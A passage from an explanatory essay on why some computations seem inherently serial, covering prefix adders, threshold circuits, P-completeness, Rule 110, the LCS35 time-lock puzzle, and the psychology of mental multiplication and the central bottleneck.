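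A *parallel-prefix adder* avoids the wait. It first sorts all the columns into three types at the same time. A column whose digits add up to 10 or more always produces a carry, one that adds up to 9 passes on any incoming carry, and one that adds up to 8 or less stops it. Neighbouring columns can then merge into blocks. If the left column produces or stops a carry, so does the block, and if it passes carries on, the block does whatever its right column does.

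In the example, the units column produces a carry and the other three columns pass it on. The first round merges the columns into two blocks. The tens and units together produce a carry, and the thousands and hundreds together pass it on. The second round merges these blocks into one that produces a carry, so four columns take two rounds. This is the pairing method from the first section, with a different operation in place of addition.

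To get every digit of the answer, the adder needs the carry into every column, not just the last. One way to find these carries is to merge each column of the left block with the whole right block in every round. For 64 columns, this takes six rounds of 32 merges. The table counts the two-input gates in binary adders of both kinds, including gates that output 1 when exactly one input is 1.

| | Gates, 64 digits | Depth, 64 digits | Gates, 1,024 digits | Depth, 1,024 digits |
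|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple-carry | 317 | 127 | 5,117 | 2,047 |
| Parallel-prefix | 704 | 14 | 17,408 | 22 |

With sixteen times as many digits, the ripple-carry adder is about sixteen times as deep, while the parallel-prefix adder needs only eight more layers. The parallel-prefix adder uses two to three and a half times as many gates as the ripple-carry adder. Other prefix designs keep the number of gates proportional to the number of digits, but are about twice as deep as this one.

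Threshold gates can find all the carries in a single step, without the rounds, using one gate per column. A carry enters the thousands column exactly when the last three digits of the two numbers add up to at least 1,000. Here 738 + 267 = 1,005, so a carry enters. A single gate can test this by multiplying the digits by weights of 100, 10 and 1 and checking whether the total reaches the threshold of 1,000.

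### Multiplying in three layers

Long multiplication means multiplying many pairs of single digits and then adding the results. In binary, the product of two digits is 1 only if both are 1, so an AND gate can compute it. One layer of AND gates can compute all n² products for two n-digit numbers. Adding the n rows of products is harder. The pairing method would do it in about log n rounds of additions.

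Siu and Roychowdhury do it in two layers, with the same trick that worked for parity. Take 7 × 6, or 111 × 110 in binary. The three rows are 0, 14 and 28, and their sum is 42. Suppose we want the digit in the eights column of the answer. Carries only move left, so we can ignore everything to the left of that column, which turns 28 (11100) into 12 (1100). The sum of what remains is

0 + 14 + 12 = 26

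The eights digit is 1 if this sum is from 8 to 15, from 24 to 31 or from 40 to 47, and 0 otherwise. So the first of the two layers has five gates that all compute the same weighted sum but have different thresholds: 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40. The output gate gives their outputs weights of +1, −1, +1, −1 and +1. A sum of 26 passes the first three thresholds, so the output gate receives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. This is the correct eights digit, since 42 is 101010 in binary.

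Every column of the answer has its own gates of this kind, and they all work at once. The whole circuit for multiplying two n-digit binary numbers, including the layer of single-digit products, has three layers and at most about 5n² gates. Hajnal and colleagues showed that with only two layers, the number of gates would have to grow faster than any polynomial in n.

The weights double from each column to the next, so for long numbers no synapse could be precise enough. But a theorem by Goldmann, Håstad and Razborov allows much smaller weights, which grow only polynomially, by using more gates but no more layers.

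In binary, 347 has nine digits and 86 has seven. This construction can multiply any two numbers of those lengths using fewer than 300 gates in three layers. If neurons could act as the gates and each layer took 10 milliseconds, the multiplication would take about 30 milliseconds, not counting the time to convert from decimal to binary and back.

Division is harder, but also has fixed depth. To divide by 0.8, for example, we can multiply by

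1/0.8 = 1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + … = 1.25

A circuit can compute all the powers side by side and then add them in a fixed number of layers. But the nth power is a product of n numbers, and multiplying these in pairs takes more rounds as n grows. The circuit can avoid this by working with remainders after division by many small primes. After division by 11, for instance, the powers of 2 leave the remainders 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6, 1 and then repeat. To multiply 8 by 5, the circuit looks up their positions in this list, third and fourth, adds 3 and 4, and reads off the seventh entry, 7, which is the remainder of 40. This turns multiplying many numbers into adding many small ones, which threshold circuits can do in a fixed number of layers.

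Researchers knew from the mid-1980s that fixed-depth circuits for division exist, but not whether a very simple program could generate them. Hesse, Allender and Barrington proved in 2002 that it could. Their *Corrigendum to "Uniform constant-depth threshold circuits for division and iterated multiplication"* (2014) withdraws part of one corollary but does not change the division result. Allender notes in a survey that division is *complete* for TC0, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class. Reif and Tate, in *On Threshold Circuits and Polynomial Computation*, gave fixed-depth circuits for other pocket-calculator functions, such as square roots, sines and logarithms.

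Long multiplication is not an inherently serial problem. The usual method on paper takes many steps in a row only because a person writes one digit at a time.

### Problems that seem to have no shortcut

Evaluating a circuit is the standard example of a problem that seems to need many steps. We get a diagram of AND, OR and NOT gates and a value for each input, and have to find the output. Because the diagram is part of the problem, the circuit can have any shape, and its depth may be close to its size. The obvious method evaluates the gates one at a time, each after the gates that feed it.

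Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that circuit evaluation is *P-complete*, meaning that it is in P and that a fast parallel method can translate any other problem in P into it. Computers are built from gates, so running a program for a million steps amounts to evaluating a circuit with at least a million layers, in which each group of layers computes the machine's next state from the last. If circuit evaluation were in NC, every problem in P would be too. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo compiled a long catalogue of P-complete problems, and a fast parallel method for any one of them would give one for every problem in P.

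A problem is not necessarily P-complete just because each step in solving it depends on the one before. When two numbers are added, each carry depends on the previous one, but a shallow circuit can still compute the sum because only a single 0 or 1 passes from one column to the next. A column can only set that carry to 0, set it to 1, or leave it unchanged, and a block of merged columns can do only the same three things. In a general circuit, hundreds of values may pass from one layer to the next, and the combined effect of two layers can be far more complicated to describe than the effect of either one.

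Arithmetic expressions, which Brent showed how to evaluate in few steps, have a shortcut for a different reason, which is that an expression uses each intermediate result only once. A circuit can use a result many times. If each of 100 gates uses the previous gate's output twice, writing the circuit as an expression takes about 2¹⁰⁰ copies of the first input.

Another example is a *cellular automaton*, a row of cells that all change together according to a fixed rule. In the one that mathematicians call Rule 110, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour. If those three cells are 000, 100 or 111, the cell becomes 0, and otherwise it becomes 1. A row with a single 1 grows leftwards like this:

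1 → 11 → 111 → 1101 → 11111 → 110001

Each row is easy to compute in parallel, since every cell can change at the same time. The question is whether we can find the thousandth row without computing the 999 before it.

For some rules, we can compute a later state without working through every step. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. After two steps, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the two cells two places away was 1 at the start. After four steps, the same is true of the cells four places away. After 1,048,576 steps (2²⁰), it is true of the cells 1,048,576 places away, so we can compute that state in one step instead of more than a million.

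Rule 110 appears to have no such shortcut. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025), a paper about artificial neural networks, uses it as an example of an inherently serial problem because it is Turing-complete, meaning that a suitable starting row can make it run any computer program. Turing-completeness alone does not show that predicting Rule 110 is inherently serial, because the automaton might need exponentially more steps than the program it runs. But Neary and Woods showed that it needs only polynomially more, which makes predicting it P-complete when the number of rows counts as part of the problem's size.

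### A puzzle of 80 trillion squarings

A time-lock puzzle relies on the idea that some computations are inherently serial. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) wanted to lock a message so that nobody could read it until a chosen amount of time had passed. A code with a short key would not work, because a thousand computers could divide up the possible keys and find the right one a thousand times sooner, so they used repeated squaring. The solver squares a number, divides the result by a large number n, and keeps the remainder, then does the same to the remainder, for t squarings in all.

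The Register's *Self-taught Belgian bloke cracks crypto conundrum that was supposed to be uncrackable* (2019) gives a small example with n = 253 and t = 10. Starting from 2, the results are

4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202, 71

Squaring a number is a multiplication, so each step is shallow. But the second squaring cannot start until the first has finished, however many computers are used.

The person who sets the puzzle has a shortcut, because they know that 253 = 11 × 23. When powers of 2 are divided by 253, the remainders repeat every (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220 powers. The exponent after ten squarings is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 144 when divided by 220, so the answer is the remainder when 2¹⁴⁴ is divided by 253. The shortcut saves little work in this example, but with a realistic n it replaces trillions of squarings with a few thousand multiplications. To use it, anyone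 else would first have to factor n, which takes far too long if the factors are large enough.

In 1999, Rivest set a puzzle of this kind, called LCS35, to lock a time capsule at MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. Its n had 616 decimal digits, and t was 79,685,186,856,218. He meant the puzzle to last 35 years. Rivest explains in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* that he estimated a computer of the time could do about 3,000 squarings a second. He expected computers to become 13 times faster by 2012 and another five times faster after that.

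Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the LCS35 time-lock puzzle on 15 April 2019. His ordinary desktop processor took 3 years and 3 months according to Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, or three and a half years according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*. A team using a programmable chip with a circuit for fast squaring finished on 10 May, after only two months.

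These times work out to nearly 800,000 squarings a second for Fabrot's computer and about 15 million for the chip. Both machines did all 80 trillion squarings, and the puzzle was solved 15 years early because each squaring became much faster than Rivest had expected. A machine that took 10 milliseconds for each squaring, the time one step takes in a chain of neurons, would need about 25,000 years.

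This is weaker evidence than a proof. Repeated squaring is not known to be P-complete, so a shortcut for it would not imply shortcuts for everything else in P. A large quantum computer could factor n and then use the puzzle-setter's shortcut. Still, mathematicians have looked for parallel methods for decades with little success. In the 1980s, *The parallel complexity of exponentiating polynomials over finite fields* described the more general problem of finding the remainder when aᵉ is divided by another number as having no known efficient parallel method. Bernstein and Sorenson (2007), in *Modular exponentiation via the explicit Chinese remainder theorem*, found a method that takes time proportional to L/log log L with a polynomial number of processors, where L is the total length of the numbers in bits. This improves only slightly on time proportional to L, because log log L is less than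 6 even if the exponent has 80 trillion bits.

### Trading depth for size

Any problem with a finite number of possible inputs can be solved in a few steps if the machine can be as large as needed, because it can store every answer in advance. As a circuit, the lookup table needs one AND gate for each input pattern whose answer is 1, and an OR gate to combine them. These gates form two layers, plus NOT gates on some of the inputs.

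The table doubles in size with each extra bit of input, so it soon becomes too large. It has 81,000 entries for products of a three-digit and a two-digit number, which a computer can easily store. For products of two eight-digit numbers, it has nearly 10¹⁶ entries, at least ten times the number of synapses in the brain.

A smaller table can remove part of the depth. In Rule 110, a cell's value after ten steps depends on 21 cells of the starting row: the cell itself and ten on each side. A table with 2²¹ entries, or about two million, therefore lets us jump ten rows at a time. Jumping 20 rows takes 2⁴¹ entries, or about two trillion, and every further row multiplies the table's size by four. A table of reasonable size can make the computation several times shallower, but a long run still takes many steps in sequence.

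Theorists have proved that computing some functions with even one fewer layer takes far more gates. In *On the Power of Small-Depth Threshold Circuits*, Håstad and Goldmann found functions that circuits of AND and OR gates can compute in k layers, with a number of gates proportional to the number of inputs. With k − 1 layers, even circuits of threshold gates need exponentially many. However, their proof covers only *monotone* circuits, in which changing an input from 0 to 1 can never change a gate's output from 1 to 0. It doesn't apply to circuits with negative weights, like the ones above for parity and multiplication.

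### How firm is the distinction?

Nobody has proved that P is larger than NC, or even that it is larger than TC0, so it is possible that no problem is inherently serial. Most researchers believe that all three classes are different, mainly because no one has found a fast parallel method for any of the many P-complete problems. A proof that P is larger than NC would have to rule out every possible fast parallel method for at least one problem in P.

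P-completeness also concerns the worst case. Liu and colleagues point out that a parallel method may still solve most instances that arise in practice. Even the ripple-carry adder rarely meets its worst case. When it adds two random 64-digit binary numbers, the longest carry typically travels only about six columns, so an adder that could detect when the carries had stopped would rarely need the time for a carry to cross all 64 columns.

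These results are about exact answers, and an approximate answer may take far fewer steps. Rounding 347 to 350 before multiplying it by 86 gives 30,100, which is less than 1% too high. In Rule 110, a random starting row usually develops into long stretches of a repeating 14-cell pattern in which eight cells are 1. A guess that a cell in a distant row is 1 will therefore be right about 57% of the time, and it doesn't require computing the rows in between.

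## Why is multiplying in the head so hard?

Multiplying 347 by 86 in the head takes about 15 operations in a row, and people have to remember most of the results until they use them in a later operation. They forget some of the digits, most often when carrying, and one forgotten digit usually makes the answer wrong. A three-layer circuit of idealised neurons could do the whole multiplication, but the brain doesn't seem to have one, so people work through the pen-and-paper method in their heads.

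### The multiplication, operation by operation

Most people start with the 6 on paper and often with the 80 in their head, but the operations are much the same. The last column of the table shows how many digits a person has to remember after each operation, including any digits of 347 and 86 they still need.

| | Operation | Interim results to remember | Digits to remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 7 = 42 | 2, carry 4 | 7 |
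| 2 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 2, carry 4, 24 | 9 |
| 3 | 24 + 4 = 28 | 82, carry 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 × 3 = 18 | 82, carry 2, 18 | 9 |
| 5 | 18 + 2 = 20 | 2,082 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 × 7 = 56 | 2,082; 6, carry 5 | 9 |
| 7 | 8 × 4 = 32 | 2,082; 6, carry 5, 32 | 10 |
| 8 | 32 + 5 = 37 | 2,082; 76, carry 3 | 9 |
| 9 | 8 × 3 = 24 | 2,082; 76, carry 3, 24 | 9 |
| 10 | 24 + 3 = 27 | 2,082; 2,776 | 8 |
| 11 | Shift 2,776 one place to the left | 2,082; 27,760 | 9 |
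| 12 | Units: 2 + 0 = 2 | 208; 2,776; answer ends in 2 | 8 |
| 13 | Tens: 8 + 6 = 14 | 20; 277; answer ends in 42, carry 1 | 8 |
| 14 | Hundreds: 0 + 7 + 1 = 8 | 2; 27; answer ends in 842 | 6 |
| 15 | Thousands: 2 + 7 = 9 | 2; answer ends in 9,842 | 5 |

The last 2 then goes in front to give 29,842. The whole calculation takes six products of single digits, four additions of a carry, one shift and four column sums. *Memory Updating and Mental Arithmetic* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2016) counts only the products and the final sum, so multiplying two two-digit numbers takes at least five steps. Counted that way, 347 × 86 would take seven.

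Most adults can repeat back about seven digits they have just heard. Here they have to remember eight or more digits after 12 of the 15 operations, while calculating. Keeping the problem in view helps at first, but the interim results alone reach nine digits.

### Lost digits and forgotten carries

*Working memory* is the small store that holds items in mind for seconds while a person uses them. In an influential model by Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch, it has three main parts. A *phonological loop* keeps words and digits available by silently repeating them, a *visuospatial sketchpad* holds images, and a *central executive* directs attention and controls what happens next. Psychologists find out which part a task depends on by keeping one part busy with a second task.

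Furst and Hitch (2000), in *Separate roles for executive and phonological components of working memory*, asked 30 students to add pairs of three-digit numbers. In one condition the students also had to repeat the word "the" once a second, which occupies the phonological loop. When the numbers disappeared after four seconds, repeating the word raised the share of wrong answers from 16% to 32%. When the numbers stayed on the screen, it made almost no difference. People therefore seem to use the loop to store the digits of the problem, but not to recall that 5 + 3 = 8.

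Keeping the problem in view also helps children. In *Working memory and children's mental addition*, Adams and Hitch (1997) found that children aged 7 to 11 could add longer numbers if the digits stayed visible.

It is hard to tell whether stored digits fade with time or newer digits push them out. In a long multiplication, both would have the same effect, because every extra operation takes time and produces new digits.

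Carrying causes trouble even when there is little to remember. In a second experiment, Furst and Hitch left the numbers on the screen and gave 24 students a harder task to do while they added. The students had to recite letters and weekdays in turn, such as "D, Friday, E, Saturday", at a steady pace.

| Carries in the addition | Wrong answers, addition alone | Wrong answers while reciting | Errors in the reciting |
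|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| One | 2% | 30% | 20% |
| Two | 12% | 45% | 25% |

Forgotten carries made up about half of the errors in the additions. The reciting also got worse with each carry, but not because people tired of reciting during longer calculations. In Furst and Hitch's third experiment, students who only recited made about as many errors in 60-second trials as in 15-second ones.

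They think carrying is hard because it interrupts a routine. After adding one column, people habitually move on to the next, and the central executive has to hold that habit back. This would explain why people often forget a carry but rarely add one that isn't there. They also mention that each carry might need a kind of mental flag, and that people might only be able to keep track of a few flags at once. Their experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

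An earlier study by Logie and colleagues in 1994 found that a second task disrupted additions with more carries no more than those with fewer. Furst and Hitch suspect that its design was not sensitive enough, partly because every problem involved a carry. A later review, *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, also concludes that carrying puts a heavier load on both the executive and the loop.

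In Furst and Hitch's additions, every carry was a 1. Multiplying 347 by 86 involves five carries (4, 2, 5, 3 and 1), so a person has to remember how much to carry as well as whether to carry. We expect this to make multiplication more error-prone, although Furst and Hitch did not test this.

Han and colleagues gave 47 young adults multiplication problems of up to two digits by two digits, along with several memory tests. In one test, digits appeared in three to five boxes, and participants had to keep updating them in their heads as instructions such as "+1" or "−4" appeared. People who did well on this test also multiplied more accurately, and their scores explained about 39% of the differences in accuracy. Scores on tests that only required remembering letters or positions, without changing them, did not predict accuracy.

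Part of that link may exist only because the box test is itself arithmetic. But in a second experiment, a test of updating positions without numbers also predicted accuracy on the harder problems. This suggests that the difficulty lies more in replacing old information with new than in storing it. *The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic* reaches a similar conclusion about addition, where keeping track of a changing sequence mattered much more than holding an image in mind.

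The patient MRF is further evidence that limited storage alone doesn't explain the difficulty. He could repeat back only three digits and forgot even single digits unusually fast, but he solved spoken problems such as 173 + 68 normally. His case is hard to reconcile with the idea that every calculation depends on the phonological loop, though 173 + 68 requires far fewer intermediate results than 347 × 86.

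### Facts that compete

People learn each of the six products of single digits at school and usually recall it by association. The psychologist Jamie Campbell proposed that a question such as 6 × 3 also activates related facts, whose answers compete with the right one. *Are Individual Differences in Arithmetic Fact Retrieval in Children Related to Inhibition?* lists 6 × 2, 6 × 4, 5 × 3 and 4 × 3 as the competitors here. A typical wrong answer is 24, the answer to 6 × 4.

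Alice De Visscher and Marie-Pascale Noël think the overlap also makes the facts harder to learn. *The two-network framework of number processing* explains their idea with 3 × 9 = 27 and 3 × 7 = 21. Both contain the digits 2, 3 and 7, so a child who has learned one will find the other harder to store. De Visscher and Noël suggest that some children who never master the multiplication table are unusually sensitive to this interference.

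The evidence on children is mixed, however. *Elementary math in elementary school* compared learning similar facts together with learning dissimilar ones. Some children benefited much more from dissimilar sets than others did, and a few did better with similar sets. The study leaves open whether these differences are real or noise. There is stronger evidence that related answers interfere with recall. *Interference during the retrieval of arithmetic and lexico-semantic knowledge* confirms earlier findings that people respond more slowly and make more errors when a wrong answer is related to the question.

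We would expect this kind of interference from neurons that compute weighted sums, since they also respond somewhat to patterns similar to the stored one. That helps us recognize a friend with a new haircut. But 6 × 3 and 6 × 4 share half their input and have different answers, and a close answer is no use when the next operation needs the exact digit.

Interference probably causes fewer mistakes than carrying does. Furst and Hitch's students correctly answered 99% of the additions that had no carry, even while reciting, so they had little trouble recalling addition facts. Multiplication facts may be easier to confuse, particularly in a problem like 347 × 86, where both 6 × 4 and 8 × 3 give 24.

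### Keeping the columns straight

A digit's value depends on its place. The 4 means forty in 347 but four in 374. In the three-layer circuit, each digit has its own input with a weight that fits its column. The visual system instead recognises a 4 wherever it appears, so the person has to keep track of each digit's column and move a whole row one place to the left before adding.

The evidence that this causes difficulty is only indirect. The fifty-year review reports that the sketchpad's role depends partly on how the problem is laid out, which makes sense if people use an image of the columns to keep digits in place. But Furst and Hitch found that digits copied from the problem into the answer accounted for only 1% to 7% of errors, although the numbers in their problems were already lined up in columns and nobody had to shift a row.

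Multiplying in the head may be hard because a particular long multiplication hardly ever comes up twice, whereas practised readers have seen the same words thousands of times and recognise them at a glance. Someone who worked out ten multiplications a day would need 22 years to get through all 81,000 products of a three-digit and a two-digit number. Evolution never prepared the brain for written numbers, but that is probably a weaker explanation, because it didn't prepare the brain for written words either.

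### How small errors add up

Suppose that each operation succeeds with probability p, and that an error in one operation doesn't affect the chance of an error in another. The chance of getting n operations right in a row is then

pⁿ

If each operation is 98% reliable, a chain of 15 succeeds about 74% of the time, a chain of 34 about half the time, and a chain of 100 only about 13% of the time. To get all 15 operations right nine times out of ten, a person would need to be 99.3% reliable at each one. Getting 100 right that often would require 99.9% reliability.

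We can use Furst and Hitch's results to test the formula roughly. While reciting, their students got 70% of the additions with one carry right. If each carry has the same, independent chance of causing an error, they should have got 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% right with two carries, and they got 55%. Without the reciting, the same reasoning predicts 96% for two carries, but the students got 88%. That prediction is unreliable because it depends on two wrong answers out of 96.

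The formula can't be exact, because some operations are less reliable than others. Those in the middle of a multiplication, when memory is fullest, are probably the least reliable. Errors may also cluster in moments of distraction. If they do, they will be concentrated in fewer problems, so more answers will be completely right than the formula predicts from the same average reliability.

Checking can help a lot. One old method is to add up the digits of each number, repeating until a single digit remains. For both 347 and 86, this gives 14 and then 5. Multiplying the two 5s gives 25, which reduces to 7. The answer, 29,842, also reduces to 7, so it passes. Someone who forgot to carry in the tens column would get 29,742, which reduces to 6 and fails.

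The check misses an error only if the wrong answer differs from the right one by a multiple of nine, as about one random error in nine does. If a person with a 74% success rate starts again whenever the check finds an error, about 96% of the answers they accept will be right, and they will need 1.3 attempts on average. This assumes that they do the check correctly and still remember the problem.

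Writing down the interim results makes each operation more reliable, though it doesn't shorten the chain of operations. If it raised the success rate per operation from 98% to 99.8%, for example, a chain of 15 would succeed 97% of the time. Other external aids seem to work similarly. *Interactivity mitigates the impact of working memory depletion on mental arithmetic performance* found that letting people interact with the materials offset some of the harm from a second task that used up their working memory.

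### Von Neumann's argument about precision

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design the first electronic computers, made a related argument in *The Computer and the Brain* (1958). He started by asking why computers of the 1950s worked with ten or twelve decimal digits, when engineers rarely know their data to better than one part in a thousand and don't need answers more precise than that.

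Simple accumulation of random errors could not explain this. If N operations each add an independent error, the total error grows only as √N. A machine with twelve-digit precision could therefore do about 10¹⁸ operations before the error reached one part in a thousand. Even the fastest machines of the time did no more than about 10¹⁰ operations on a problem.

Von Neumann's explanation was that later operations can amplify earlier errors. If each operation makes an existing error 5% larger, 425 operations in a row make it about a billion times larger (1.05⁴²⁵ ≈ 10⁹), enough to turn an error in the twelfth decimal place into one in the third. Long chains of arithmetic therefore need far more precision in their steps than in their answers.

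He then applied this to neurons. He believed that they represent quantities by how often they fire, usually 50 to 200 times a second, and that this limits their precision to two or three decimal digits. With the same 5% growth per operation, an initial error of 1% would become as large as the quantity itself after about 94 operations. He concluded that the brain must use methods with less "logical and arithmetical depth" than ordinary mathematics. His example was the retina, which reorganises the image in only three successive synapses.

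The brain's low precision comes with greater reliability. Losing one digit of a number can make a computer's result nonsense, while losing one spike out of a hundred changes a nerve's signal by only 1%. The idea influenced early work on artificial neural networks. *Brain Wars*, a post on the blog Language Log, quotes a text on the perceptron, an early learning machine, that cites von Neumann on logical depth and adds that the brain seems to reach many results "directly" rather than analytically.

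The argument has two weaknesses. The first is that many neurons can represent a quantity together, and averaging over them cancels much of the noise. Von Neumann himself mentioned that relationships between the signals in different nerve fibres might carry information.

The other weakness in von Neumann's argument matters more for mental arithmetic. Amplified errors are a problem for quantities that can drift, such as firing rates, but the digits in a calculation are discrete. A remembered 28 may turn into 26, but it doesn't gradually become 28.3, and recalling it correctly removes any small disturbance. So the argument explains why the brain would avoid long chains of approximate arithmetic, but it doesn't directly explain why people get 347 × 86 wrong.

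His further suggestion fits the multiplication better. He thought that when people do mathematics, they may be using a secondary language on top of the nervous system's own, much as one computer can run a program that imitates another. Imitation is slow because each operation of the imitated machine takes many operations of the real one. A person who does 15 operations in half a minute spends two seconds on each, which is enough time for about 200 neurons to fire one after another.

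### How fast calculators do it

Some people multiply much larger numbers in seconds. They might know more arithmetic facts, take fewer steps, arrange the digits better in memory, or calculate in parallel.

Rüdiger Gamm, a German calculating prodigy, can work out ninth powers and fifth roots, and divide one prime number by another to 60 decimal places. In *Basic and Exceptional Calculation Abilities in a Calculating Prodigy* (1999), Pesenti, Seron and colleagues tested him on multiplication, powers and short-term memory. They attribute his skill to very efficient long-term memory storage and recall, knowledge of calculation methods, and a good short-term memory.

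In 2001 Pesenti's group also compared Gamm's brain activity with that of six non-experts during complex calculations. He used areas that they did not, including some in the right prefrontal cortex and the medial temporal lobe that support long-term memory of events. The researchers think he stores interim results in long-term memory, where the usual limit of about seven digits doesn't apply. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single person, and the scans measured blood flow, which changes much too slowly to show the order of his operations.

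Gamm's divisions are probably long calculations. In long division, each digit depends on the remainder from the previous step, so 60 decimal places take at least 60 consecutive steps unless he already knows part of the answer. To get nine out of ten divisions right, he would have to be about 99.8% reliable at each step. But he only has to remember one remainder at a time.

Knowing more facts also lets a person take fewer steps. To multiply 347 by 86, for instance, one can start with 350 × 86, which is the same as 700 × 43, or 30,100. Subtracting 3 × 86 = 258 leaves 29,842. This takes about ten operations instead of 15, and the only long interim result is a round number. Neuroscience News reports that another expert calculator, Yusnier Viera, described adding an extra step to turn unfamiliar problems into familiar ones. Ordinary people who trained in multiplying two-digit numbers also became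 much faster, partly through better memory and partly through more efficient methods.

In some stories about savants, who combine an exceptional skill with a developmental condition such as autism, answers simply appear in their minds. Much of the evidence comes from single cases and savants' own reports, but these reports can't rule out steps that the brain carries out without the person's awareness. Some of the feats also need less calculation than they seem to, such as naming the weekday of any date. A year has only 14 possible calendars, and their sequence repeats every 400 years.

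Mental abacus users have a different method, and researchers have tested larger groups of them. Pupils learn to calculate first on a real abacus, then on an imagined one. A common type has a column for each decimal place, with one bead worth five and four beads worth one each. To add 6 to 8, the user takes 4 away from the ones column and adds one bead to the tens column. This leaves 14, with the carry already in place. Users thus avoid two difficulties of the paper method, remembering carries and keeping the columns straight.

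*Stanford researcher explores whether language is the only way to represent numbers* (2011) describes Priyanshi Somani, who at 11 was the reigning mental calculation world champion and calculated with a mental abacus. The study behind that news story, *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus* (Frank and Barner, 2012), tested children in India who had learned the method. Frank and Barner concluded that the children stored the abacus in visual working memory as a series of columns, each a separate unit with its own pattern of beads. Tasks involving words disrupted practised users' calculations relatively little.

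Other experiments also suggest that the users really do rely on an image:

- Giyoo Hatano and colleagues tested 54 abacus users of different skill levels. According to *A comparison of mental arithmetic performance in time and frequency domains*, the more skilled they were, the less a verbal task disturbed their memory for digits and the more a visual one did.
- Three Japanese champions could remember far more digits than other people but no more letters or names of fruit, as *Neural Plasticity following Abacus Training in Humans* recounts. Their advantage was specific to digits, which an abacus can represent.
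- *Abacus in the Brain* tested a skilled user 13 months after a stroke. She recalled 12 sequences of digits correctly when she saw faces or grey rectangles during the delay, but only 6 when she saw pictures of an abacus.

Mental abacus users have a better layout in memory, but that doesn't show whether they also calculate in parallel. *Neural Processing Mechanism of Mental Calculation Based on Cerebral Oscillatory Changes* compared the timing of brain activity in abacus experts and other people, and suggests that experts may process numbers in parallel while non-experts work serially. *Sequential Neural Processes in Abacus Mental Addition*, a study of one expert, found signs that visual and movement-related processes follow one another. These results don't answer the question, because a calculation can be parallel across columns and still have several stages.

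A better test is how the time grows with the length of the numbers. If people could do all the digit products at once, multiplying eight-digit numbers would take hardly longer than multiplying five-digit ones. In 2025, Guinness World Records reported that Aaryan Shukla, a 14-year-old from India, had multiplied ten pairs of five-digit numbers in about 52 seconds and ten pairs of eight-digit numbers in about 2 minutes 35 seconds. He therefore took about 5.2 seconds for each five-digit problem, which has 25 digit products, and about 15.5 seconds for each eight-digit problem, which has 64.

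Both times work out to between four and five single-digit multiplications a second, so the time grows roughly in proportion to the work. This looks like very fast serial calculation. Two records from one person can't prove it, especially since the times presumably include writing down the answers and we don't know his exact method. At the same pace, the six multiplications in 347 × 86 would take less than a second and a half.

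Shukla is therefore perhaps twenty times as fast as an ordinary person, but he still seems to work out the products one at a time. The six products in 347 × 86 don't depend on each other, and the brain already stores the facts it needs for them. Limited memory explains why people lose the results, but not why they can't recall all six at the same time.

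## Why does deliberate thought take one step at a time?

People can't work out the six products in 347 × 86 all at once because deliberate thought seems to pass through a stage that handles one decision at a time. Psychologists call this stage the *central bottleneck*. The evidence for it comes from tasks much easier than multiplication, such as pressing a key when a tone sounds. The cause of the bottleneck is less certain. The brain has more than enough neurons to make several simple decisions at once, so the better explanations concern how its neurons are connected.

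### Two easy tasks in quick succession

Suppose a person has to press a left key for a low tone or a right key for a high one, and also has to name the colour of a light. If the light comes on a second after the tone, naming its colour takes no longer than it would alone. If the light comes on only a twentieth of a second after, the person still presses the key on time but names the colour late. This delay is called the *psychological refractory period*.

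One task uses the ears and fingers and the other uses the eyes and voice, so competition for the same senses or muscles can't explain the delay. *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking* (Yue, Newton and Marois, 2025) notes that the delay also occurs when one of the tasks involves working memory or mentally rotating an object.

The usual explanation divides each task into perceiving the stimulus, choosing the response and making the movement. Perception and movement for different tasks can overlap, but the brain can choose only one response at a time. Suppose that in both tasks perception takes 100 milliseconds, choice 200 and movement 100, so that either task alone takes 400. The tone sounds at time zero, and the person chooses the response to it between 100 and 300 milliseconds. The light comes on at 50 and the person has perceived it by 150,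 but can't begin choosing a colour name until 300. That choice ends at 500 and the response at 600, which is 550 milliseconds after the light came on and 150 more than the task takes alone.

In general, the delay is

P₁ + C₁ − S − P₂

where P₁ and C₁ are the times for perceiving the tone and choosing the key, P₂ is the time for perceiving the light, and S is the gap between the tone and the light. If the result is negative, there is no delay. Each extra millisecond in the gap removes one millisecond of delay until none is left.

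To locate the bottleneck, experimenters lengthen one stage and see whether the response to the light slows down. With the same numbers as before, lengthening a stage by 50 milliseconds should have these effects:

| What takes 50 ms longer | Time to name the colour, 50 ms gap | Time to name the colour, 500 ms gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 550 ms | 400 ms |
| Perceiving the light | 550 ms | 450 ms |
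| Choosing the colour name | 600 ms | 450 ms |
| Choosing the key for the tone | 600 ms | 400 ms |
| Pressing the key | 550 ms | 400 ms |

When the gap is short, perceiving the light more slowly doesn't delay the name, because the extra time fits into a wait that would have happened anyway, but choosing the name more slowly delays it by the full 50 milliseconds. A slower key press doesn't delay the name, since the choice stage is free as soon as the person has settled on a key.

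*The Brain's Router* (Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues, 2010) describes experiments in which people behave this way when they do one task and then compare numbers. Writing "three" instead of 3 slows the comparison when the first task is long over, but not when the two tasks come close together. Choosing numbers that are closer in size, which makes the decision harder, slows the comparison in both cases. So people can read a number while they wait, but they can't compare it with another.

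### Looking for the queue in the brain

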